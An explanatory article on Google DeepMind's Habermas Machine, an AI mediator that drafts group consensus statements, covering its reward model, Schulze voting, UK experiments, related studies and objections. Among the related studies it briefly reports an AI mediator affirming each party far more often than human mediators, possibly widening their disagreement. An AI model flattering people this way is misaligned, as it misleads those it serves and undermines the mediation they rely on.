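# Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine and whether AI mediation can find common ground

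## How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind research system that reads each member's written opinion in a small group and drafts a group statement, a short text that all of them might endorse. It uses large language models, which are AI systems trained on text to predict and produce text. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, presented the system and reported experiments in which UK residents preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

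The system addresses old problems with deliberation, in which people exchange reasons before a group decides or states a view. The best-known public form is the citizens' assembly, in which a representative group of residents, chosen by lot, learns about an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations. France, Canada and Iceland have used large assemblies on national policy. But assemblies are expensive and take a lot of time, and they work only up to a limited size. Members can also be heard unequally, since some adopt extreme positions to gain influence and others adjust what they say to win the group's approval.

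Google DeepMind's approach resembles caucus mediation, in which a mediator deals with each party privately and the parties do not talk to each other. Here the mediator is a machine, and all communication passes through it in writing. No member can dominate a live discussion, but members also lose nonverbal cues and any chance to build relationships, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. One might also doubt that people who never communicate directly are deliberating at all. Each member's reasons do reach the others, but only in the form the mediator gives them.

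The group statement is meant to express common ground, which is weaker than agreement. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), describes common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of the conversation without necessarily believing it deep down. The statement can set out shared values, or it can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Someone who endorses it may only mean that it is a fair account of the group's views and a usable basis for continuing the discussion.

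The Habermas Machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and its designers cite his theory of communicative action as their inspiration. Habermas proposed that agreement will emerge in the public sphere when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions.

### The 2022 predecessor

Much of the design dates from two years earlier. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Chinchilla (trained it further on examples of the task) until it could write consensus statements for groups of four or five. Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each question, the fine-tuned model wrote 16 drafts, and a second model predicted how strongly each group member would agree with each draft.

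That left the problem of turning several predicted scores into one verdict. The 2022 system used a social welfare function, a formula from welfare economics:

$$W_\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here $u_i$ is member $i$'s predicted agreement, and $\alpha$ sets how much extra weight the formula gives to the least satisfied members. At $\alpha=0$ the result is the average, which is the utilitarian rule. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score in the group, which economists call the Rawlsian rule after the philosopher John Rawls. At $\alpha=1$ the exponent is undefined, so the geometric mean is used instead. Suppose one draft scores 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1 among five members and another scores 5 with all of them. The first draft wins under the utilitarian rule, by 5.8 to 5, but the second wins under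 the Rawlsian rule, by 5 to 1.

Participants rated the predecessor's best statement above their favourite among the other members' opinions in 65% of comparisons, although nobody had written those opinions with consensus in mind. When the researchers silently left a member's opinion out of the prompt, that member agreed less with the resulting statement, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. So the statements depended on what the particular group had written and weren't just agreeable prose. The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference to either the average rating or the lowest one.

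The later system used rankings instead of welfare functions. Combining scores assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, which Bakker and colleagues said they assumed for simplicity. In the 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues call this assumption questionable and note that it may favor participants who dramatically overstate how much they like or dislike an option. Rankings avoid this problem but lose information, because a ballot with C above B does not show whether the voter finds B slightly worse or intolerable. The argument for the change is mostly one of principle, since the 2022 data gave no sign that people preferred one welfare function's results to another's.

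### One round of deliberation

In the *Science* experiments, groups of up to five people spent about an hour working through three questions on UK public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. Chinchilla had generated 10,000 candidate questions from 175 examples the researchers wrote, and about 5,500 remained after vetting. Participants rated their position on each question before and after the session.

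A round on a single question lasted around 15 minutes. Each member first had five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. Opinions averaged 65 words and typically gave reasons as well as a position. The machine then returned several candidate statements, normally four according to *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer that draws on the paper's supplementary materials. Members rated each statement for how strongly they endorsed it and how well argued it was, then ranked the whole set, and a count of the rankings determined the winner.

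Each member then wrote a short critique of the winning statement, again in private. The machine used these critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to generate a set of revised statements, which the members rated and ranked as before. Finally, each member chose between the initial winner and the revised winner and filled in a short survey. Participants knew that an algorithm was writing the statements.

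*Habermas Machine* describes an example session from the supplementary materials, in which a group discussed compulsory voting. The first winning statement granted that compulsion might have benefits but mostly opposed it. It also proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, which no participant had suggested. The revision changed only minor details, and four of the five members ended up opposed to fining people who do not vote. This is quite impressive mediation, since a large part of a good mediator's job is finding options nobody has mentioned. It also put the machine's own policy idea into a text written in the group's name.

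The machine does not check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they write. If participants' opinions are ill-informed, the group statement may be too.

### Drafting and predicting

Before the members vote, the machine chooses which statements to show them by running a simulated election, in which it predicts how they would vote on a larger set of drafts.

The first component is the generative model, a fine-tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It receives the question and all the opinions, and writes 16 candidate statements. The same prompt yields different drafts because generation is partly random. To show a group four statements, the machine repeats the whole procedure four times, producing 64 drafts in all.

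The second component is the reward model, a much smaller Chinchilla with 1.4 billion parameters and an extra layer that outputs a single number. It takes the question, one member's opinion (plus that member's critique, in the second phase) and one draft. The number estimates how much that member would agree with the draft. With five members and 16 drafts, one simulated election requires 80 of these estimates.

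The reward model learned from rankings that real participants had made. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs, so that a ranking of four statements gave six comparisons of the form "this person preferred $s$ to $t$". They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r_i(s)$ is the score for member $i$ and statement $s$, the probability that this member prefers $s$ to $t$ is

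$$P_i(s \succ t)=\frac{e^{r_i(s)}}{e^{r_i(s)}+e^{r_i(t)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i(s)-r_i(t))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the model so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, and both scores belong to the same person. Add 10 to every score for one member and no prediction changes. Comparisons of this kind therefore cannot show whether one member is happier with a draft than another member is, but they do show the order in which each member would put the drafts. That order is all the later system uses. (The 2022 reward model also learned from pairs, which makes it harder to defend picking out the "least satisfied" member by comparing scores across people.)

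### The simulated election

The machine now has a prediction of how each member would rank the 16 drafts. It picks a winner from these rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the options in pairs. The same rule decides the real vote among the members.

A small invented case shows how it works. Five members are discussing the voting age, and there are three drafts. A supports lowering it to 16 for all elections, B supports keeping it at 18, and C supports lowering it for local elections first. Two members rank A over C over B. Two rank B over C over A. The fifth ranks C over A over B. For each pair of drafts, the rule counts how many members prefer one to the other:

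| Pair | Members who prefer the first | Members who prefer the second | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| C against A | 3 | 2 | C |
| C against B | 3 | 2 | C |
| A against B | 3 | 2 | A |

C, the compromise, wins under the Schulze method because it beats each of the others 3 to 2. Only one member ranks it first, while A and B have two first choices each, but the members who rank A or B first all prefer C to the other side's draft. Many familiar voting rules would reject C. Counting only first choices would leave A and B tied, with C last. Ranked-choice voting that eliminates the last-placed option and transfers its votes would drop C first, and A would then win with the fifth member's support.

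Sometimes no draft beats all the others because the majorities form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories. A chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. One draft ranks above another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than the strongest chain from the second to the first.

Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule with independence of clones, which stops very similar options from splitting the vote. This matters more here than in most elections because a language model asked 16 times for the same thing will often produce near-copies. Suppose someone adds a fourth draft to the example, almost identical to A, and A's two supporters divide between them. B would now lead on first choices alone, with two votes to one for each of the other drafts. C would still beat every other draft 3 to 2 in the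 pairwise comparisons. The explainer *Habermas Machine* gives resistance to strategic voting as a second reason for choosing the rule.

### What the training added

The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. (The 2026 follow-up reports a training sample of 2,110.) The researchers fine-tuned the generative model in three rounds, each with new participants. In each round, people rated the quality of the model's statements, and those averaging above 5 out of 7 became examples for it to imitate, so human experts didn't have to write example statements. The researchers kept 12 topics out of the fine-tuning so that they could test the system on unfamiliar ones.

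In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues report ablations, experiments that remove one component and measure the effect. The simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. Predicting the members' votes and choosing among many drafts helped more than teaching the model to write better ones. By contrast, in the 2022 predecessor, fine-tuning increased agreement much more than selecting among drafts did, with estimated effects of 0.40 and 0.12 on the same statistical scale. The two systems differ in too many ways to say what caused the change, so the importance of the election is better treated as a finding about this version than about AI mediation in general.

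If the reward model predicts poorly for some people, for example those who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, their simulated ballots will be wrong even if the count is correct. The researchers compared the small reward model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger Google model that they prompted but did not fine-tune. Gemini predicted participants' rankings better than chance but significantly worse than the small model. The follow-up attributes this mainly to the small model's training on human preferences for this exact task. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and whether a current model would still predict less accurately without fine-tuning is an open question.

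### Code, data and present use

Google DeepMind has put the questions, the human feedback data and code in public repositories. The code can run the procedure by prompting an ordinary language model, and its worked example uses four drafts rather than 16. Running it this way tests the same sequence of steps, but not the two fine-tuned models behind the *Science* results.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), by outside researchers, used this material to compare the prompted version and the original machine's statements with methods that search for a good statement a few words at a time. It scored each statement by how improbable it was under a language model prompted with the opinion of the worst-served member. Lower is better, and the best search method averaged 2.87, the prompted version 9.67 and the original 15.69. These scores are limited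 evidence against the Habermas Machine because the comparison covered only three scenarios, no people rated the statements, and the scoring model, Llama 3.1 8B, had also written every statement except the original machine's. The paper mentions the different source model as a possible explanation for the original's worse score.

As of late 2026, no published evidence shows that a government, citizens' assembly or company has used the Habermas Machine for a real decision. The virtual citizens' assembly in the *Science* paper was an experiment. In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues still discuss applications as possibilities and list questions to settle before any deployment: how to secure the system, how to protect the privacy of people who submit sensitive opinions, and who should be responsible for training and running it.

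The closest thing to a public successor is Habermolt, a website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe it in *HABERMOLT*, a report co-written by Michiel Bakker of the original team. The site keeps the single consensus statement and the Schulze method, but the agents write the opinions, draft the candidate statements and rank them, and users can correct all of it afterwards. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations among 159 agents. Taking people out of the writing has led to repetition. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents produced without consulting their users began with the same phrase.

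## What the UK experiments measured and found

The evidence on how well the Habermas Machine works comes from experiments that Tessler and colleagues ran with UK adults between January and August 2023. They registered the sample sizes and main analyses in advance. Seven experiments evaluated the system, three of them as successive cohorts doing the same main task:

| Experiment | Participants | What the groups did |
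|---|---|---|
| Main task (three cohorts) | 1,692 in 349 groups | Went through the full procedure, including critiques |
| Critique exclusion | 245 in 50 groups | Ranked statements written with and without sight of their critiques |
| Opinion exposure | 372 in 75 groups | Read and rated each other's opinions, with no group statement |
| Human mediator | 439 in 75 groups | Compared the machine's statements with a person's |
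| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Went through the full procedure on nine set questions |

The assembly members were a representative sample of the UK population. The other participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform, but reweighting the data to correct for demographic imbalance gave similar results.

### The comparison with human mediators

For this test the researchers recruited groups of six and made one randomly chosen member of each group the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received some training in writing group statements and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. These bonuses could add roughly half to their base pay. In each of four rounds, the other members compared one statement from the machine with one from the mediator. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

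The lead is reliable but modest. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the machine's chance of winning a comparison at between 53.5% and 61.4%. Members also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and thought them better argued. The odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as great for endorsement and 1.54 times as great for quality.

Length may explain some of this. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, even though the researchers had tried over several pilot tests to get the mediators to write more. Length affected both rankings and ratings. The machine still led in endorsement after a statistical control for length, but the main article reports no such control for the rankings behind the 56% figure.

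The two sides also worked under different conditions. The machine chose among 16 drafts by predicting how the members would vote, while the mediator spent several minutes writing a single statement. Neither got a critique round, so the experiment is best read as a comparison of first drafts. The missing round probably matters more for the human mediators, since a large part of their job is taking a draft back to the parties and hearing what is wrong with it.

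A separate group of 155 outside raters judged the machine's statements to be clearer, more informative and less illogical than the human ones, better at capturing the majority view and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. They saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority view or were polarising, yet the one-page summary printed with the article lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which outside judges rated the machine higher. The abstract is also imprecise. In it, Tessler and colleagues write that 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to human ones and rated them "more informative, clear, and unbiased", but only 439 people took part in the comparison, and the ratings for clarity came from the outside raters.

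### What the critiques added

At the end of each main-task round, participants chose the revised statement over the initial one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time in the three cohorts, and the preference held after controlling for length. This margin is wider than the machine's lead over human mediators. The two margins aren't strictly comparable because they come from different kinds of choice, but they suggest that asking people what is wrong with a draft is at least as valuable as having a machine write it.

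People may also like a revised statement simply because they worked on it, an effect psychologists call effort justification. The critique exclusion experiment tested this by having everyone write critiques, but using those critiques to generate only some of the statements they then ranked. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, again after controlling for length, so the critiques improved the text itself.

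### Whether groups became less divided

People can endorse a statement without changing their minds, so the researchers also compared members' ratings of positions such as "Taxes are too high", on a seven-point scale, before and after the session. Group agreement is the gap, in percentage points, between the share of members who agree with a position and the share who disagree. If four of five members agree to any extent and one disagrees, group agreement is 80 minus 20, or 60 points. A split of three against two gives 20, and unanimity gives 100. A neutral member counts for neither side, so three against one with one neutral gives 40.

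Group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts, or about 8 on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority raises the score by 40 points, so an average rise of 8 is equivalent to one person switching in every fifth group and nobody else moving. The score reflects only which side people are on. A change from strongly to slightly opposed leaves it unchanged, while a change from slightly opposed to slightly in favour counts as a full switch. The share of groups in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort, with similar shifts in the other two.

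Participants' own reports fit this picture of limited movement. In 60.3% of cases they said their view had not changed, and in 30.1% that it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in 66.6% of cases they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least a quarter of cases, participants said their view had not changed but still preferred the group's wording to their own.

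The opinion exposure experiment tested whether finding out what others think was enough to bring people closer without mediation. Members rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and group agreement did not change (the estimate was a fall of half a point). The article's summary says these people "directly exchanged views", which overstates their contact, because they could read and rate but not reply. The experiment shows that the full procedure does more than silent reading, but it does not compare the machine with an ordinary conversation. It also left out the critique phase, so these participants had one less reason to think hard about the issue.

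The human mediator experiment also left out critiques, but it did find convergence. In rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's, positions converged about as much as they did under the machine. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the caucus procedure may be responsible, rather than anything special about the AI. If so, a competent person following the same steps could also reduce division, and the machine's advantage would be mainly speed and cost. The evidence is thin, however, because the analysis was exploratory and covered only rounds in which the group preferred the human's statement. Members had also read the machine's statement in those rounds.

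People who endorsed the final statement more strongly moved further towards where the other members had started. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement allows people to shift. This interpretation has a similar problem, because someone already coming round to the group's view will naturally be keener on a statement of it.

### Majorities and minorities

A system that aims for broad endorsement could do well by favoring the majority. The researchers could check for this because about 77% of the main-task rounds (803 of 1,047) began with some disagreement.

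They used a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers (here 768) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question they encoded one sentence that agreed with the position and one that disagreed, and drew a line between the two. Every opinion and group statement then got a score for where it fell along that line. The scores for opinions correlated with the positions people had reported at 0.64, which is good enough to be useful but leaves more than half the variation unexplained. The next step was to treat each statement's score $g$ as a weighted average of the members' opinion scores $x_i$:

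$$g\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i x_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i=1$$

The minority's weight is the sum of $w_i$ over its members. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the initial statements was proportional, at 0.29. In the revised statements it rose to 0.36. If everyone in the majority scored 100 and everyone in the minority scored 0, the initial statement would fall at 71 and the revised one at 64.

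Although the statements leaned slightly towards the minority, people's opinions shifted towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%, and ratings as a whole moved in the majority's favour. Two findings count against simple conformity as the explanation. Members of the opinion exposure groups could also see which side had more people but did not converge, and groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not move further towards the majority. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the content of the statements changed people's minds. That is possible, but the conclusion rests on failing to find a relationship with a fairly noisy measure.

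The weights also measure only where a statement stands between yes and no. A statement can move a few points towards the minority by softening its tone while leaving out the minority's reasons. The outside raters did not think the machine included minority views any better than the human mediators had.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. Endorsement was about as high as among the crowdsourced participants, and agreement within groups rose again.

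Opinion shifted across groups on five of the nine questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong only for prisons and asylum, where the chance of so large a change in ratings arising by luck was below one in a thousand. For the other three, the chance was below one in twenty, which is weak evidence when testing nine questions at once. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. Views on Brexit did not change. *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), the GovLab's report on a talk at Northeastern University, records Tessler's assessment that the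 shifts were small but significant and that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

The model's political leanings could have produced these shifts, although the researchers found no sign that groups which saw more statements on the "agree" side moved further in that direction. The assembly also had no comparison group that answered the same questions without deliberating.

It also left out expert testimony and fact-finding, which are a large part of what citizens' assemblies do. The 12-point rise on asylum therefore came from members reacting to the machine's summaries of each other's existing knowledge. According to The GovLab, Tessler accepted at the Northeastern talk that the approach is "minimally deliberative".

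### Gaps in the design, and later experiments

Participants gave their final positions at the end of the session, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. No budget, law or other decision depended on the statements, so people had little reason to exaggerate, bluff or hold out for a better text. Tessler and colleagues see no reason why the results should be specific to the UK, but they tested nowhere else, and they did not compare the machine with professional mediators. A commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, points out that the study also did not measure whether participants came to understand or respect one another more.

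As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have published a direct replication. The closest design is in *Beyond Moderation*, a Stanford working paper on a system that writes consensus statements between rounds of online discussion, puts them to a vote and proposes what to discuss next. Participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes, and the effects were strongest among those who started with the most extreme views. Most other experiments concern AI facilitators, which manage a live discussion but don't write a statement for the group. These experiments can't confirm the Habermas Machine's results, but some are relevant to the gaps in the evidence.

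The best evidence on lasting effects comes from the United States. In *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* (Fishkin and colleagues, 2025), 962 people discussed climate and energy policy by video in 104 small groups in 2021, while 661 controls only filled in the questionnaires. An automated moderator managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet members and stepped in over uncivil language. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 policy questions. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. A year later, the importance people gave to climate change predicted which party they wanted to control Congress, but only among those who had deliberated. The intervention was much more intensive than the Habermas Machine's, with balanced briefing materials and expert panels, and the study had no arm with human moderators. The study shows that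 deliberation under an automated moderator can have lasting effects, but not how much the moderator contributed.

A Finnish experiment did include human moderators. In *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Herne and Grönlund randomly assigned 671 people to discuss drug policy and fuel prices in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on a platform with an automated one. Participants in all three groups learned, shifted their views in the same direction and became less polarised, with only slight differences between the groups. This fits the suggestion that the procedure accounts for most of the effect, although the automated moderator did none of the writing that the Habermas Machine does.

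Studies comparing newer language models with people have had mixed results. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, and an AI always played the angry buyer. Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 58% with a novice human mediator and 54% with no mediator, but these differences were well within chance. The AI mediator calmed people down, and it suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to step in, compared with 7% for the human mediators. It may also have increased the value of the deals reached when the two sides cared about different things, but that result was borderline.

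Other comparisons found drawbacks. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay and colleagues, 2025), participants valued an AI facilitator's help in organising information but found it more distracting than a human facilitator, apparently in part because its messages were much longer. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), people prepared for a negotiation by talking privately with an AI or a human mediator. The AI affirmed what they said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Afterwards, people who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important. A mediator that agrees too readily with each party in private could widen their disagreement.

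One encouraging result on mutual respect comes from Revel (2026), *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, in which some of 1,173 US participants thought an issue through with a chatbot before meeting in small groups. Their discussions scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on a standard index of quality than those of groups that had not reflected beforehand, and they reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them. Reflecting without the chatbot helped much less.

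Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested AI facilitation on a decision with a right answer, which political questions rarely have. They gave 138 groups of three a hiring task in which each member had different facts, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. Without help, 32.6% of groups unanimously chose correctly, compared with 56.5% of groups with an AI facilitator that did not know the answer. Some of the gain may reflect extra agreement rather than better judgement, because success required all three votes and facilitated groups were far more likely to vote unanimously.

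The experiment with the most at stake found no significant gain in agreement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, another Google DeepMind study, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide a real $7,200 among charities. After five minutes of talk, groups already agreed so closely that there was little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having the AI facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, although it did not make participation more equal. One version of the facilitator also cut the average allocation to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points compared with groups that had no facilitator. Parisi and colleagues think this happened because the facilitator kept restating members' proposed allocations, including unusual ones, which gave those numbers more weight in the discussion.

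## Objections about legitimacy, scale and manipulation

Political theorists who object to the Habermas Machine argue that a statement can be popular with a group without resulting from deliberation, and that such a statement shouldn't carry the authority of a deliberating group's conclusions. They mostly don't dispute the experimental results. Other objections concern what happens when the group is much larger than five, or when someone involved wants to rig the result.

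### Agreement without argument

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) makes the legitimacy objection most fully. In the theory of deliberative democracy, collective decisions are legitimate when free and equal citizens have justified them to one another in public. Members of a Habermas Machine group write twice and evaluate twice, always alone, and never have to justify their reasons to someone who rejects them. So when a member moves towards the group, they are responding to a text that an algorithm selected because it predicted they would find it acceptable, and no other member has persuaded them.

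Some of this is overstated. The statements contain reasons, the members' critiques change them, and people in the opinion exposure experiment who only read each other's views did not converge. But the point about selection is right, because the machine picks the draft it predicts will win the vote, and nothing in the procedure tests whether the draft's argument is good. Human mediators also choose words both sides can accept, and nobody thinks this makes a divorce settlement void. But the parties to a settlement only have to accept it, whereas deliberation should also improve what people think.

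Palomo Hernández adds that the designers misread Habermas. In Habermas's theory, participants in a discussion must be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their positions. That doesn't mean the discussion should end in agreement, and in 2022 Habermas called consensus "unattainable". He did require that any conclusion, and even the rules of the procedure, stay open to challenge. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025) also uses Habermas's theory to question what kind of agreement the machine generates and how inclusive and rational it is, but grants that AI can benefit deliberation.

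In April 2025 the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Habermas had distanced himself from the project. According to a blog post on the article, *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), he thought the name was promotional and that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. Google DeepMind had acted without his approval or involvement, as the European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) also recounts. The company replied that it did not intend to use his name for any future project or service. Habermas died in 2026 (Thesis Eleven, *Jürgen Habermas (1929-2026)*, 2026). The designers' 2026 follow-up still uses the name.

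Tessler and colleagues have a good reply to the charge that the machine forces agreement. Common ground can include a recorded disagreement, so a group could finish with an agenda for its next discussion. Members might also think an outcome is wrong but accept it as legitimate because the process was fair. The follow-up treats the machine's statements as proposals that people can reject, within a larger process. For example, a human facilitator might edit the machine's drafts, or a large online exercise might set the agenda for a citizens' assembly. This is hard to reconcile with Palomo Hernández's claim that the machine's final statement is treated as closed to further debate. He acknowledges that he is judging the published design, since only the design team has used the tool.

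The reply does not supply the missing exchange of reasons, but organisers could, by having the group talk before or after the machine drafts its statement. In Revel's experiment, people thought an issue through with a chatbot and then talked to each other, and groups that disagreed benefited most. The objection largely does not apply to an AI that prepares people to argue with one another. Organisers could also let members reject all four statements, because the procedure currently declares a winner even if the whole group dislikes every one.

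### Relationships, politics and ownership

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, objects that the procedure removes friction between people. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argues that this friction is important to democracy because disagreements and emotional responses show participants what others value. He also worries that people who believe the machine is neutral may read its statements less critically.

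Tessler and colleagues concede that a policy everyone supports in principle may fail in practice if the people involved don't trust each other. But they regard it as an open question whether a good proposal requires trust, and they point out that most policies affect far more people than could meet in person to build it. They also cite surveys from the UK experiments, in which participants felt most of the time that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure. These results are reassuring about the participants' experience, but they don't answer Sætra's objection, because people who never meet their opponents are unlikely to feel pressured by them and may not come to understand them either.

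Even a perfect statement might change little, because a government can ignore it as easily as a poll. Palomo Hernández argues that small forums affect politics only through bodies such as parties and civil society groups, which the machine's procedure leaves out. These bodies can bargain over years and, unlike an hour of drafting, give the losing side a reason to keep taking part, because it may win next time. Ordinary citizens' assemblies have the same weakness, and he accepts that many of his criticisms apply to them too.

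Palomo Hernández asks why Google would care about deliberative democracy, and answers that research on a socially useful AI system works as marketing and may soften demands for regulation. He offers no direct evidence of such a motive, but the concern about ownership holds regardless, because whoever runs the mediator decides what participants discuss and how. In the experiments, the researchers supplied the example questions and removed any generated ones they thought likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández observes that the examples included horoscopes but not, say, the regulation of large technology companies, but he notes that the system would work just as well on questions participants had chosen themselves.

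### Whether people would accept it

The best available survey evidence is discouraging. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each person read about six tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or aggregating opinions. The survey randomly assigned three of the tasks to an AI and three to humans. When an AI did the task, people were less interested in taking part and expected lower-quality deliberation.

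The respondents judged short descriptions and may change their minds with experience. The UK participants knew that an algorithm was writing their statements and still liked them. But they had already agreed to take part in an online study, so their reactions don't show how many people would have refused to take part.

Refusals matter because a citizens' assembly gets its authority from resembling the population. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people who saw more risk in AI were especially reluctant to take part, and that this divide did not follow the usual lines of education or social background. An assembly could therefore match the population on age, class and region and still contain too few people who distrust AI. Organisers could also recruit by attitude to AI, but this would work only if enough sceptics agreed to come.

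### From five people to a thousand

The UK experiments tested groups of up to five people. Models can now process far more opinions at once. At the participants' average of 65 words each, a thousand opinions come to 65,000 words, which is within current models' limits. It is harder to produce a useful statement from that many opinions and to check whether it is accurate.

Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups might lead to short, bland statements. The voting rule could favour such statements. Suppose 1,000 residents are split almost equally over whether to spend a transport budget on buses, cycle paths or road repairs, and everyone's second choice is a draft that calls for better transport for all. The vague draft beats each of the three plans by about two to one. The compromise in the voting-age example won for the same reason, but it proposed an actual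 policy. A larger group also leaves less room for each person's view. A statement of 126 words, the machine's average in the comparison with human mediators, has about 25 words per person for a group of five, but only about one word for every eight people in a group of 1,000.

Habermolt, the site where AI agents deliberate for their users, provides some evidence of this trade-off. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of writing a consensus statement across ten deliberations. Two AI judges scored how specific each statement was on a five-point scale, where 2 means it gives a direction but no specifics. They also judged whether each statement represented each agent's view better than a plain summary did.

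| Method | Specificity (two judges) | Preferred to plain summary (two judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own ranking system | 2.2 and 1.5 | 62% and 93% |
| One model told to be specific | 3.9 and 2.9 | 26% and 87% |

Low and colleagues conclude that representative statements tend towards generic language, but the two judges disagreed about how large a drawback there is to being specific. One thought it was very large and the other thought it was small.

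The other difficulty is checking the statement against the opinions. A member of a group of five can read all the opinions in a minute or two and see whether the statement is fair, but reading a thousand would take more than four hours. A sentence based on an opinion that nobody wrote could easily go unnoticed, and omissions are just as hard to spot. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had several language models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order of the opinions affected the results. The Habermas Machine gave minorities at least proportional weight, but it did so in groups of five and with a model trained to predict each member's response.

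The remedy that Tessler and colleagues propose is to work in stages. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten:

| Stage | What the machine reads | Statements produced |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | Ten residents' opinions | 100 |
| Clusters | Ten table statements | 10 |
| Whole group | Ten cluster statements | 1 |

Each of the 111 statements is based on only ten short texts. A suspicious resident could trace their own opinion up through the stages by checking one statement at each, reading roughly 3,000 words instead of 65,000.

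Dividing people into groups creates problems familiar from electoral districts. If a bare majority settled every stage, six residents at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000, could decide the outcome for everyone. The machine does more than count votes for and against, and random seating would make such an uneven arrangement very unlikely. A more realistic worry is that the process would overlook a thinly spread minority. If 100 people share an unusual concern and sit one to a table, every table might leave it out, and no later stage could recover it. If the same people sat together, they would fill ten tables, all of which would support it. Someone must also decide who ranks the drafts above the first stage, because the reward model learned to predict the preferences of individuals, not of whole tables.

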